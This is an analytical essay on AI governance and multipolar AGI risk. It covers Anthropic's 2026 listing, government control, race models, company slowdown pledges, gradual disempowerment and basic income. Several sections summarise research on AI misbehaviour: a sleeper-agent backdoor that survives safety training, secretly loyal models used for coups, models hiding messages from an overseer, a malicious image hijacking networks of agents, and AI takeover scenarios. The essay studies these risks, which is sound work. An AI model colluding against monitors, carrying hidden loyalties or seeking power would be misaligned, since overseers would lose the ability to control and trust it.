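Anthropic's stock market listing in November is the clearest recent evidence of private ownership. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* values the company at about $1.5 trillion at that price. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at just over $97.

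The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) calls Anthropic the first publicly traded frontier AI company. That is true only among companies that do little besides AI, and perhaps only in the United States. Google's parent has been listed for decades, and China's Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Amodei and his six co-founders together own about 10% of Anthropic.

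The listing went ahead while the Pentagon was still fighting Anthropic in court. In 2020, by contrast, Chinese officials stopped the payments company Ant Group from listing two days before trading was due to begin, after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised financial regulators. The share sale would have been the world's largest. The comparison suggests that American companies still have much more room to defy their government than Chinese ones, even though Washington tried to punish Anthropic.

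The listing also sets a public price for nationalisation. At the offer price, a stake the size of the one in Intel would cost nearly $150 billion, about 17 times what the government paid for its Intel shares. Full ownership would cost ten times as much, and pension funds and ordinary savers who held the stock would have reason to oppose a seizure below the market price.

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to make its systems safe, and that it would "not bend to either business or political pressure". Business pressure may be harder to resist than political pressure. The Korea Times reports that Anthropic has nearly $900 billion of computing commitments with partners including Amazon and Google, and it will need enormous revenue to meet them. Governments can also still exert control over a listed company. Boeing has public shareholders,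 but the Pentagon has great influence over what it builds.

### Which forms of control have appeared

In the table, each row gives the furthest that a government or group of governments has clearly gone.

| | What companies train | What they release | Who owns them |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Companies decide, with pressure from defence contracts | Companies decide, and officials may ask for a delay | Private investors, with no known federal stake in a frontier developer |
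| China | Companies decide, with some official pressure | Officials must clear most public chatbots | Mostly private investors, with small state holdings in some |
| European Union | Companies decide, with legal duties to reduce risks | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Mostly private investors |
| India | Subsidised chips favour chosen projects | Mostly companies | Mostly private investors |
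| Gulf states | State-backed developers choose their own projects | State-backed developers decide | State funds own some developers and part of several American ones |

The weaker forms of control are now common. Governments act as large customers, set conditions for sale and buy minority stakes. No government is known to have used the strongest forms at the frontier, such as merging rival developers into one project, seizing a leading company or taking command of its training runs. American officials came closest to forcing a developer to supply the government when they threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, but they dropped the threat when the company refused.

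This record fits a forecast of growing government influence much better than one of governments soon taking ownership. It is weak evidence about what would happen after a major attack or a sudden jump in capability, because no government has had to decide how to handle a system it believed was AGI. The first binding order to stop a training run, or to hand officials a model its developer had refused to supply, would be a much larger step than any in this record.

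## Whether several AGIs would be safer than one

Governments have so far allowed several rival developers to operate, and the leading developers are only weeks or months apart. If this continues, several AGIs could appear in quick succession. Whether that would be safer than a single AGI depends largely on how much damage one bad system could do while good ones tried to stop it.

### Advocates and allies

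Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer several superintelligences to one. They imagine that each new AGI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AGI defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that the winner is aligned. If many AGIs survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned, so humanity will have powerful advocates.

A large population makes the outcome much more predictable than a single AGI does. Among 1,000 such AGIs, the number of aligned ones would almost always fall between 80 and 120. Whether that is safer depends on what the aligned 10% could do against the other 90%.

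Humans might also have some influence, as small states do in alliances. Suppose two rival AGIs each hold 45% of the world's power and humans hold 10%. Neither AGI can outweigh the other without human support, so humans can ask for a lot in return. If the split is 60, 30 and 10, the stronger AGI can ignore both the weaker one and humans, even if they form an alliance.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that a long war between AGIs could destroy humanity as a bystander, even if many of the AGIs were aligned. Their preference for several AGIs therefore assumes that lasting conflict would be rare.

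They also use "aligned" to mean aligned with humanity, while developers usually try to make an AI do what its developer or users want. A single obedient AGI could give its owner enormous power, which Forethought counts among the dangers of a single project. Several obedient AGIs with different owners would make this concentration of power less likely. But *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that owners with diverging interests can come into conflict even if every AI obeys its owner perfectly.

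### Learning from a failed attempt

If a single AGI takes control of the world, its builders have to get its alignment right the first time, because nobody will be able to correct it afterwards. If several AGIs have similar power, the others might contain a faulty one, and developers could use what they learned to build a better successor. People rarely solve hard engineering problems without this kind of feedback. For example, developers found the methods that now make chatbots behave fairly well by trial and error on earlier models. Researchers could hardly have designed those methods in 2015, because nobody had yet seen a large language model.

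This is a good argument about failures that people notice and survive. It is weaker for an AGI that hides its aims until it can act on them, because people might not survive its first visible failure. A single project can also learn from its own weaker models, so having several projects helps mainly with failures that appear only in a full AGI.

A population of AGIs that starts out mostly aligned may not stay that way. Suppose unaligned AGIs double their resources every year, while aligned ones spend a tenth of their gains on people and so grow by only 90%. If the two groups start with equal resources, the unaligned AGIs will have about 1.7 times as much after ten years and 13 times as much after fifty. The aligned AGIs would have to slow this divergence while they were still strong enough to do so, perhaps by enforcing laws or taxes that applied to every AGI.

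### More systems, more chances of disaster

Aaron Scher argued the opposite in a reply to Forethought's essay on a single Western project. He compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn of good and bad balls. More projects mean more draws, and he thinks a bad draw does more harm than a good draw does good. If each system has a 5% chance of being misaligned, the chance that at least one is misaligned is 5% with one project, 14% with three and 40% with ten. Racing between developers could also make each draw riskier.

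Scher thinks destroying humanity is easier than protecting it. People die easily, and an AI might not need to kill many, because threats could be enough to gain control. He also expects superintelligent AIs to produce about a century of technological progress in five years, including many lethal technologies. Aligned AIs would need a defence against each one. If they had a 95% chance of stopping each of ten independent threats, their chance of stopping all ten would be only about 60%.

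More projects also give thieves more targets. In Scher's example, a thief has a 50% chance of stealing the model from a single project. With three projects, the thief might have to divide the effort and have only a 33% chance against each, but the chance of at least one theft succeeding would rise to 70%.

One reply to Scher was that a single good project might rescue the rest. It could find a reliable way to align AI and share it, or produce convincing evidence that ordinary training makes AIs seek power, which would persuade other developers to take more care. Scher gave a shared solution a 75% chance of meaningfully changing the risk of catastrophe, and convincing evidence a 30% chance, but he doubted that companies would give their competitors such valuable secrets. The hope is most reasonable while AI is still too weak to design weapons that could kill everyone, because the other projects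 would have time to respond to a careless project's mistakes.

### How many aligned systems are enough

The two sides could agree on how likely each AGI is to be aligned and still disagree about how many AGIs would be safest. Suppose there are ten equally powerful AGIs, and whether each is aligned is independent of the others. The table shows the chance of safety under different assumptions about how many of the ten must be aligned.

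| Chance that each system is aligned | One system | Ten, if all must be aligned | Ten, if six aligned are enough | Ten, if one aligned is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 35% | 99.8% | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | 38% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | Almost 0% | 0.01% | 65% |

If each of ten systems has probability p of being aligned, the probability that all ten are aligned is p^10, and the probability that at least one is aligned is 1 − (1 − p)^10. The probability that at least six are aligned is the sum of the probabilities of exactly six, seven, eight, nine and ten.

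Whether ten AGIs would be safer than one depends on how well aligned systems can defend against misaligned ones. Suppose each system independently has a 90% chance of being aligned. On Scher's view, one misaligned system is enough for disaster, so ten AGIs are safe only if all ten are aligned, which has a 35% chance. If six aligned systems can hold off the other four, ten AGIs are much safer than one.

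The 10% case supports Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein less than their thought experiment suggests. If each of ten systems independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, there is a 65% chance that at least one is aligned, but only a 26% chance that at least two are and a 7% chance that at least three are. Ten systems are therefore safer than one only if one or two aligned AGIs can protect humanity from the other eight or nine.

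Having several AGIs is also a poor substitute for making each one safe. If humanity needs at least six out of ten systems to be aligned, ten are safer than one only when each has more than about a 58% chance of being aligned, and less safe when the chance is lower.

The calculation assumes that the ten AGIs are equally strong and all exist at the same time, but the first might have a head start. With a patchwork AGI, a network of more specialised agents, it might not be clear how many systems to count.

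### Attack and defence

The number of aligned systems needed for safety depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how much harm an attacker can do for a given effort compared with what it costs to prevent that harm. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer a simple model of this balance between two AGIs. They call the time the first AGI needs to attack A, the time the second needs to defend itself D, and the time by which the second lags behind L. The first wins if

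A < L + D

Suppose the second AGI is about 60 days behind the first, an attack takes about six days, and a defence takes about three. Even with some uncertainty about each number, the first AGI almost certainly wins. If the lag is about 15 days and an attack takes about 30 days, the first AGI's chance of winning falls to about 0.3%. The time each AGI takes to become capable of attack or defence doesn't affect the result, because the model assumes it is the same for both.

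The leading American developer has typically been about seven weeks ahead of the next one. With that lag, the second AGI could defend itself in time only if the first needed more than seven weeks to attack. This conclusion may be too pessimistic, because the model assumes that one successful attack disables the victim permanently, while victims of real cyberattacks often recover. But it may also be too optimistic about people's safety, since an AGI might protect its own computers and leave humans exposed.

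In cybersecurity, the advantage may move from attackers to defenders as both sides spend more. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side can find only one. The defender then has a 1% chance of fixing the flaw that the attacker found. If both sides can find all 100, the defender can fix every one. Very capable AI could therefore make software safer eventually, though there might be a dangerous period before people installed the fixes.

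Biology may favour attackers for longer. A new virus can spread by itself, while defenders have to develop a vaccine, manufacture it and give it to billions of people. Ten AGIs might therefore be safer than one if the main danger were hacking, but more dangerous if it were engineered disease. Governments can make defence easier before AGI exists, for example by improving air filtration in buildings and preparing factories to make vaccines quickly.

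### Systems that fail alike

AGIs from different developers probably wouldn't fail independently. Developers use similar designs, train on much of the same text and hire each other's researchers, so an alignment method that fails for one may fail for all of them. It may be more likely that nearly all AGIs are aligned, or nearly none, than that exactly one in ten is.

Suppose each of ten systems still has a 90% chance of being aligned overall, but there is a 5% chance of a shared flaw that makes all ten misaligned. The next table compares this case with complete independence and with ten systems that always succeed or fail together.

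| Condition for safety | Independent | 5% chance of a shared flaw | Always alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten are aligned | 35% | 55% | 90% |
| At least six are aligned | 99.8% | 95% | 90% |

Shared flaws weaken both arguments. Ten similar systems add less of the risk Scher describes than ten independent ones would, but they also protect less. If six aligned systems of the ten are enough for safety, a shared flaw raises the chance of disaster from about one in 600 to one in 20.

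Today's models do tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. As developers approach AGI, their systems could therefore become more alike.

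Some of this agreement could come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) allowed for this by looking at how other models answered the same questions, and still found shared failures among 38 models.

They also tried to predict which models would fail together by compressing pairs of models' written responses. Two texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. The pairs with the most different patterns had about half as much excess shared failure as the most similar pairs. A government that wanted real variety among AGIs might need a test like this, because counting companies wouldn't be enough.

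A group of models that make similar errors can do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best single model answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, while a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the others often outvoted it.

Mistakes on exams are only weak evidence about AGIs' goals. They matter more directly for oversight, because developers often use one AI to check another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked their answers correct when it shared their mistakes.

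Failures can also spread between systems. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which a single malicious image could take over a network of up to a million AI agents as they exchanged messages. The number of steps needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of agents. If the number of infected agents doubled at every step, 20 steps would infect a million.

Relying on one good project to rescue the rest carries a risk. If every developer adopted its alignment method, each AGI would probably be safer, but a hidden flaw in the method could affect all of them. Developers could keep some independence by sharing safety research but testing it with different methods and models.

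### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Even AGIs that are individually safe could do harm together. Hammond and colleagues sort these failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, based on the agents' goals and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same goal but their actions are incompatible. Hammond and colleagues trained one version of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules and another on Indian ones. When an emergency vehicle approached, one model moved right and the other left, and they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Models without this training failed in only two. Two aligned AGIs from different companies could get in each other's way like this while trying to stop a third. Better communication should solve most such problems, though it may not help when the systems have only a fraction of a second to react.

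Conflict occurs when agents with different goals end up with a worse result than they could have reached by cooperating. In simulations called GovSim, researchers gave 15 language models a shared fishery, a shared pasture and a pollution problem to manage. The most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. In another experiment, five models each controlled eight simulated countries, and all five escalated to some degree, even from a neutral starting position. Humans would depend on many of the same resources as AGIs, so a conflict between AGIs could harm them even if they weren't its target.

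Agents collude when they cooperate in a way that people don't want. Researchers asked one model to hide a secret message in ordinary text so that a second model could read it but an equally capable overseer would not notice. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%, although neither had any special training for the task. The older GPT-2 showed no ability to do it.

Simple software may already collude in real markets. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017, and profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two competing stations. The algorithms appear to have learned to keep prices high, which can happen without their owners planning to collude. In July 2026, many AI agents acted together in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

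Most of the experiments used models that are now several years old, so their exact failure rates are weak evidence about AGI. More capable systems will probably coordinate better, but this could make collusion worse. Conflict may also persist, because it depends on agents' goals as well as their abilities. If several misaligned AGIs could secretly work together, a few aligned ones would provide much less protection. An AI overseer might even help hide the actions of the system it was watching.

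### Whether AGIs would bargain with humans

AGIs with different goals could still prefer a deal to a war. Suppose two equally strong AGIs compete for resources worth 100, and a war would destroy 40. Each would have an even chance of winning the remaining 60, so each could expect 30 from fighting but would get 50 from an equal split.

Humans would be included in such a deal if they could offer or withhold something valuable. At first they could, because people would still run power stations, chip factories and armies. If human cooperation raised the total value from 100 to 110, the AGIs would have reason to give humans up to 10 in return. Once machines could do the same work, that reason would disappear. Humans would therefore do better to negotiate early, and they would need a way to make the AGIs keep their promises after human help had lost its value.

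Negotiations can fail even when everyone would gain from a deal, because each side may exaggerate its strength to get better terms and the other may not know what to believe. Hammond and colleagues suggest that AIs could partly solve this by letting others inspect their code, on condition that the information would not be used against them. AGIs might become very good at reaching agreements with each other, while humans, whose minds cannot be inspected, would find it harder to prove that they would keep their side of a deal.

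If AGIs made agreements that none could break, they might act as one system pursuing a mixture of their goals. This would resemble Bostrom's singleton, and the agreements would protect humans only if at least one AGI had insisted on it. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the deal between the rival AIs does not protect humans, and the AIs kill them.

A few aligned AGIs could be enough to prevent that if the others honoured their agreements. Suppose aligned systems held a tenth of the total power and received a tenth of the resources. If the economy had grown a hundredfold, their share would be ten times today's entire economy, which could support everyone very well. This is the best case for Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's 10% minority, because the minority only has to make a fight harmful enough that the majority would rather share, even if the majority would win.

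But caring about people would also give an aligned AGI a weakness. A rival could threaten to kill people unless the aligned AGI gave up some of its resources, a threat that would have no effect on an AGI indifferent to human life. The aligned AGI could promise in advance never to give in, which might discourage such threats, but people would die if a rival carried one out anyway.

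## What competition among several builders does

The safety of an AGI depends partly on how rushed its builders are. Competing builders push each other to move faster, but they also keep watch on each other. A single builder would have neither that pressure nor that scrutiny. Forethought weighs these effects by comparing one Western AGI project with several.

### One Western project or several

If the United States merged its developers, none of them would have to fear losing the lead to another American company by spending an extra month on testing. Forethought expects this benefit to be smaller than it looks, because teams inside one large project may also race each other, and a government could restrain several companies by regulation without merging them. Competition can even improve safety, because companies publish safety research to look responsible and have good reason to look for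 flaws in each other's models.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, relies on this kind of competition, which he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the company in front, and that staying in front speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race on capabilities as well as safety, which is not worthwhile if even the best safety practices are inadequate.

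A merger could also change the race with China, in either direction. By pooling its chips, an American project might build a longer lead and then use some of that time for safety work. A project 12 months ahead, for example, could stop for six months and still be first. But China might respond by merging its own developers, trying harder to steal American models, or blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. A government that had merged its companies to beat China would also find it politically hard to stop, even when stopping was most important.

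It is equally hard to predict whether one project or several companies would better prevent the theft of models. A single project would have fewer security systems that a thief could try to breach, and the government would probably protect it. But it would also be a more valuable target, so attacks might be more serious and come earlier, before its defences were ready. If the project grew larger than the companies it replaced, it would have more staff and buildings to infiltrate. Forethought thinks a merger would protect models better against weaker thieves than against China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying. Several companies could also be secure enough if the government set strict standards or guarded them itself.

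Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power. Competing companies have to sell good models cheaply, or customers go elsewhere. A single project could keep its best model to itself, and no rival would have the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. The project would also work more closely with the president. A government could let private companies adapt and sell the project's models, and forbid the project from lobbying or investing in the media. But Forethought asks what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring such rules.

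Forethought tentatively concludes, mainly because of this danger, that centralising would probably do more harm than good. The strongest reply is that the answer depends on how likely people think AI is to escape human control. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which it says is lower than many people's estimates. Suppose a merger would cut the chance of an AI takeover by a fifth but raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship by three percentage points, and that both would be equally bad. If the chance of a takeover were 10%, the merger would remove two points of risk and add three, but if it were 40%, the merger would remove eight and add three. Forethought doubts that the reduction in takeover risk outweighs the added risk of dictatorship, but has not modelled this.

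### How a small group could seize power

A coup normally needs the help of many people, who can refuse. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

AI could remove that obstacle. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for Forethought by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes several ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed only him. People inside a developer could secretly train a model to serve them while it appeared to serve everyone, then sell it to the army and the ministries. Or they could keep for themselves a model far better than anyone else's and use it to plan, hack and persuade.

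The secret version is technically plausible. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, which shows that a hidden instruction can survive such training. But the researchers had planted the instruction themselves, so the experiment gives little evidence of how easily a small group could plant one without colleagues noticing.

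The number of builders matters for each method. A competitor with a similar model makes exclusive access hard to keep. An army with two suppliers can use one company's AI to check the other's. With more builders, more independent experts can look for a hidden loyalty. If four teams each had a 30% chance of finding one, the chance that at least one team succeeded would be 76%. But rivals can test only the product on sale, where a well-hidden loyalty might never show, so outside inspectors with access to the training process would help more than another competitor.

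Having several builders also means that several groups could try to seize power. Competition offers little protection against a president who already commands the army and can pressure every supplier, unless some suppliers are willing to refuse him.

### A game model of the race

In a 2025 RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon ask when two countries would rush to build AGI. In their model, the countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that moves resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one of them builds AGI first.

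The winner receives A and the other country receives a smaller benefit, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than half. When either country accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for accidents, misuse and war. A country facing a rival at the baseline pace gains by accelerating if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

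Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 20%. Accelerating alone then brings an expected gain of 18, before subtracting the cost. The table shows one country's expected payoff at a low and a high cost.

| What the two countries do | Payoff if c is 10 | Payoff if c is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 70 | 70 |
| This country accelerates alone | 78 | 58 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 42 | 22 |
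| Both accelerate | 60 | 40 |

With a cost of 10, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever its rival does, each country does better by accelerating, so both accelerate and get 60 when they could have had 70. With a cost of 30, neither wants to accelerate if its rival is careful. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate should do the same, because the danger is already there and holding back only makes it more likely to lose.

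In the high-cost case, a country should therefore hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 60% (18/30) likely to do the same. More builders would make that confidence harder to reach, since one careless builder is enough to create the danger. Four rivals who were each independently 85% likely to hold back would all do so only about 52% of the time.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Let p be the chance that it does not arrive in a given round, C what each country earns in the meantime if both are careful, and F what a country earns by accelerating alone. If each country sticks to one pace throughout, careful development is stable when

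((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x) × (A − B) − c) < C − F

With the low cost of 10 and a 10% chance of AGI in each round, the payoff per round has to be about 0.9 higher for care than for speed. If the chance of AGI rises to 50%, the difference has to be 8. Countries can also threaten to accelerate permanently after any breach, but this threat deters less when few rounds are left, so agreements would be weakest just before AGI, when they matter most.

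The model assumes that governments choose how fast companies move and that both countries have the same information and beliefs. Lobbying can shape those beliefs. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting the race with China in advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. If both governments believe that winning is worth far more than coming second, they will accelerate even if the belief is false.

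*Racing to the Precipice*, an older model of AI development by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, found that extra teams can increase the danger of a disaster, and so can better information about how capable each team is. A team that knows it is slightly behind can see that skipping precautions might put it ahead. This doesn't contradict the case for inspections, because inspectors can report whether a rival is keeping its safety promises without revealing how capable its AI models are.

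### The calls to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signers included Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for pacing automated AI research, but signing did not commit anyone to slow down.

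In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for further steps on 12 September. He thought AI's growing role in building its successors had drastically sped up progress since the summer, and the attack on Hugging Face alarmed him. He feared that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He wanted companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, developers in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on pace, and governments to seek an agreement with China. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access, the only one of these steps it could take alone.

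*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. OpenAI also promised to admit evaluators. The Chinese-language UA.News article *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that Elon Musk supported a slowdown, while Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang disagreed and President Trump was sceptical. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if companies trained fewer models. The developers have a commercial interest too, since each new model costs more than the last and investors might welcome a slower pace.

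### What the companies have done since

In September OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models to improve their safety and security. It later said the pause had hurt it competitively and gave this as a reason for shared standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

Anthropic's largest concession, on 30 November, was delaying the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026) reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from making models more capable to safety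 and security work, and that more than 100 other employees will follow. Smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time.

Google kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's plan, counts four Gemini 4 releases between mid-October and 18 November. These releases show how little Anthropic's restraint constrains other builders, though they aren't evidence that Google sped up, because it probably trained the models largely before the September calls.

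A short delay may do little harm to a company that slows down alone. The RAND model seems unable to explain such a delay because it allows only two speeds. Anthropic had the highest-scoring public model when Amodei announced its six-week delay, which was slightly shorter than the median time a company stays in the lead. The same delay would have been harder on a company further behind. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, but this is weak evidence that investors approved, because the company also joined a major stock index that day.

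Anthropic and OpenAI have both shown that a leading developer can choose to slow down briefly. There is no good evidence yet that frontier AI development as a whole has slowed.

The companies have partly kept their promise to admit evaluators. METR's long study at Anthropic was a real change, but Mowshowitz argues that the companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, because protecting trade secrets makes it expensive and annoying. This is a serious weakness because, in the game model, builders' restraint depends on being able to check what their rivals are doing.

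### Why a law might succeed where promises fail

Competitors who agreed to slow down together might break cartel law. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal, UA.News reports. In his September plan, Amodei suggested limited exemptions for cooperation on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*.

Dario Amodei now wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model can help build its successor. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that regulators could also block the training or use of models that passed a capability threshold without matching safeguards. A binding rule would address the trust problem because a careful company would no longer have to guess what its American rivals were doing.

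OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published a few hours after Amodei's proposal, is less specific about enforcement. It calls for limits on how far AI can surpass people, which developers could raise as safeguards improved. To pass the first threshold, a developer would have to show that it could reliably monitor its model's behaviour. OpenAI also says competition "helps prevent a concentration of power", so it wants several builders under a shared limit. UA.News notes that OpenAI did not say what role governments should have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

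Critics of Amodei's plan worry about who would hold the new powers. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, told Freedom Bunker's readers in effect that Amodei had thought hard about aligning AI but had given no thought to aligning the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects large companies to write rules that keep smaller ones out. Amodei would apply the rules only to developers at or near the frontier, but he would let regulators set that threshold.

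Competition from China remains the main objection to an American law. The Substack essay *America First* asks whether the United States could slow down alone, on the grounds that no other country can produce a frontier model. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A 90-day wait would use up half of a six-month lead if Chinese developers kept their pace. The lead would shrink less if they rely on distilling American models, since they would have to wait too.

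### Losing influence without a takeover

Even without an accident or a coup, years of competition could leave people with less and less say, as Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Evolution by selection needs only individuals that differ, pass on their traits, and spread at different rates because of those traits. AI systems meet all three conditions. Developers build new models from successful old ones, and customers run more copies of whatever works best.

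Suppose one company pays staff to review every decision its AI makes about a customer, which adds 5% to its costs, and a rival skips the review. If customers can't tell the difference, the rival can charge less and grow, and other companies will copy it. This can happen even if nobody wants customers to be treated worse. Hendrycks expects the same competitive pressure to favour AI systems that deceive people or gain power when doing so is advantageous.

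In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagined one way this competition could end. Companies automate their management one job at a time. The automated companies then trade mainly with each other, too fast for people to follow, and any company that stops to consult its human directors loses business. Eventually they use up things people need to live, such as drinking water. Shutting one machine down would not help, because a competitor would take its place. Aligning every AI with its owner would not be enough either, because each machine may already be doing what its owner asked.

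*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the argument to culture and government. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. A state that drew most of its revenue from AI companies and defended itself with machines would have less reason to listen to citizens. These losses of influence could also reinforce each other, since companies that no longer needed workers could spend their profits on lobbying for laws that suited them.

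### Whether law, ownership and customers can prevent it

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in these accounts every feedback loop makes the problem worse and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He expects the prospect of advanced AI to provoke political movements and conflict well before machines run everything. The employees' statement of July 2026 is a small example of this.

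Law has stopped similar races before. Britain's Factory Act of 1833 banned most textile mills from employing children under nine and sent inspectors to check, so mill owners who refused to hire young children no longer had to compete with owners who hired them. A rule requiring human review of important AI decisions could work the same way. But the workers who later won stronger factory laws could strike, and their countries needed them in wartime. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will lose this kind of leverage, so laws passed while they still have it are more valuable.

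Property gives people some protection even if nobody needs their labour. Shareholders can vote and collect dividends without working. But their votes give them little control if they can't understand what an automated company is doing, and people who own no shares have no vote.

Customers may be a stronger check for now. Household spending is about two-thirds of the American economy, so most companies have to please people, directly or indirectly. Buyers can also change which traits selection favours. People bred dogs to be friendly, and they could similarly reward trustworthy AI if they could recognise it. The pressure towards deception that Hendrycks describes is strongest where buyers can't tell which AI is trustworthy, so public tests and penalties for false claims would help. This check would weaken if people's incomes fell, or if automated companies sold more and more of their output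 to each other.

A single builder would escape most of this commercial pressure at home, but whoever ran it would decide how much to spend on human interests. With several builders under common rules, more people would share that decision. The rules would still apply only within the country, and a country that required expensive human oversight might lose business to one that did not. Countries would then face the same choice as the two players in the RAND model, where moving faster repeatedly means giving up a little human influence.

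## Basic income as a response

Customers can influence automated companies only while they have money to spend, and most people get theirs from wages. If AGI pushed wages down, governments could replace part of the loss with a universal basic income (UBI). Much of the money would have to come from whoever owned the AGI, so the policy depends on who that is and whether a government can tax them.

### Why many owners might not protect wages

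Suppose an accountant earns $60,000 a year and an AI service can do the same work. A single company selling the service might charge $40,000. Five companies would undercut each other until the price was close to the cost of chips and electricity, perhaps $5,000. This competition would make accounting cheaper, but no employer would then pay a person much more than $5,000 for the same work.

The accountant would gain something as a customer. If she spends $20,000 on housing and $40,000 on everything else, and AI makes everything else three-quarters cheaper, she needs only $30,000 to live as before. A wage of $5,000 would still leave her $25,000 short. Part of the income she lost goes to customers through lower prices, and part goes to the owners of AI, chips, power stations and land. Dividing that ownership among a thousand companies would not help her if she owned no shares in any of them.

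Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, describes this as a change in what is scarce. He gives each economic age a production function, a formula for how inputs become output:

| Age | Output | What is scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Before industry | A × F(T, L) | Land |
| Industrial | A × F(K, L) | Labour |
| AGI | A × F(K, L + M) | Nothing that machines can produce |

A is technology, T is land, L is labour, K is ordinary capital such as buildings, and M is AI and robots. Before industry, population grew until most people earned just enough to survive. In the industrial age, companies could build more factories but couldn't make more workers, so pay rose roughly 20-fold along with output. The plus sign in the last row means a machine adds exactly as much output as a worker. Every new machine then makes labour less scarce, and wages fall towards the cost of the machines.

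Korinek assumes that robots will be able to do any physical job soon after AGI arrives. If robots took another 20 years, plumbers and nurses would stay scarce for longer, although former office workers would compete for those jobs.

### When wages would hold up

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide all work into small tasks and let machines take over the simpler ones first. Labour stays scarce, and wages stay high, as long as

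K / L > Φ / (1 − Φ)

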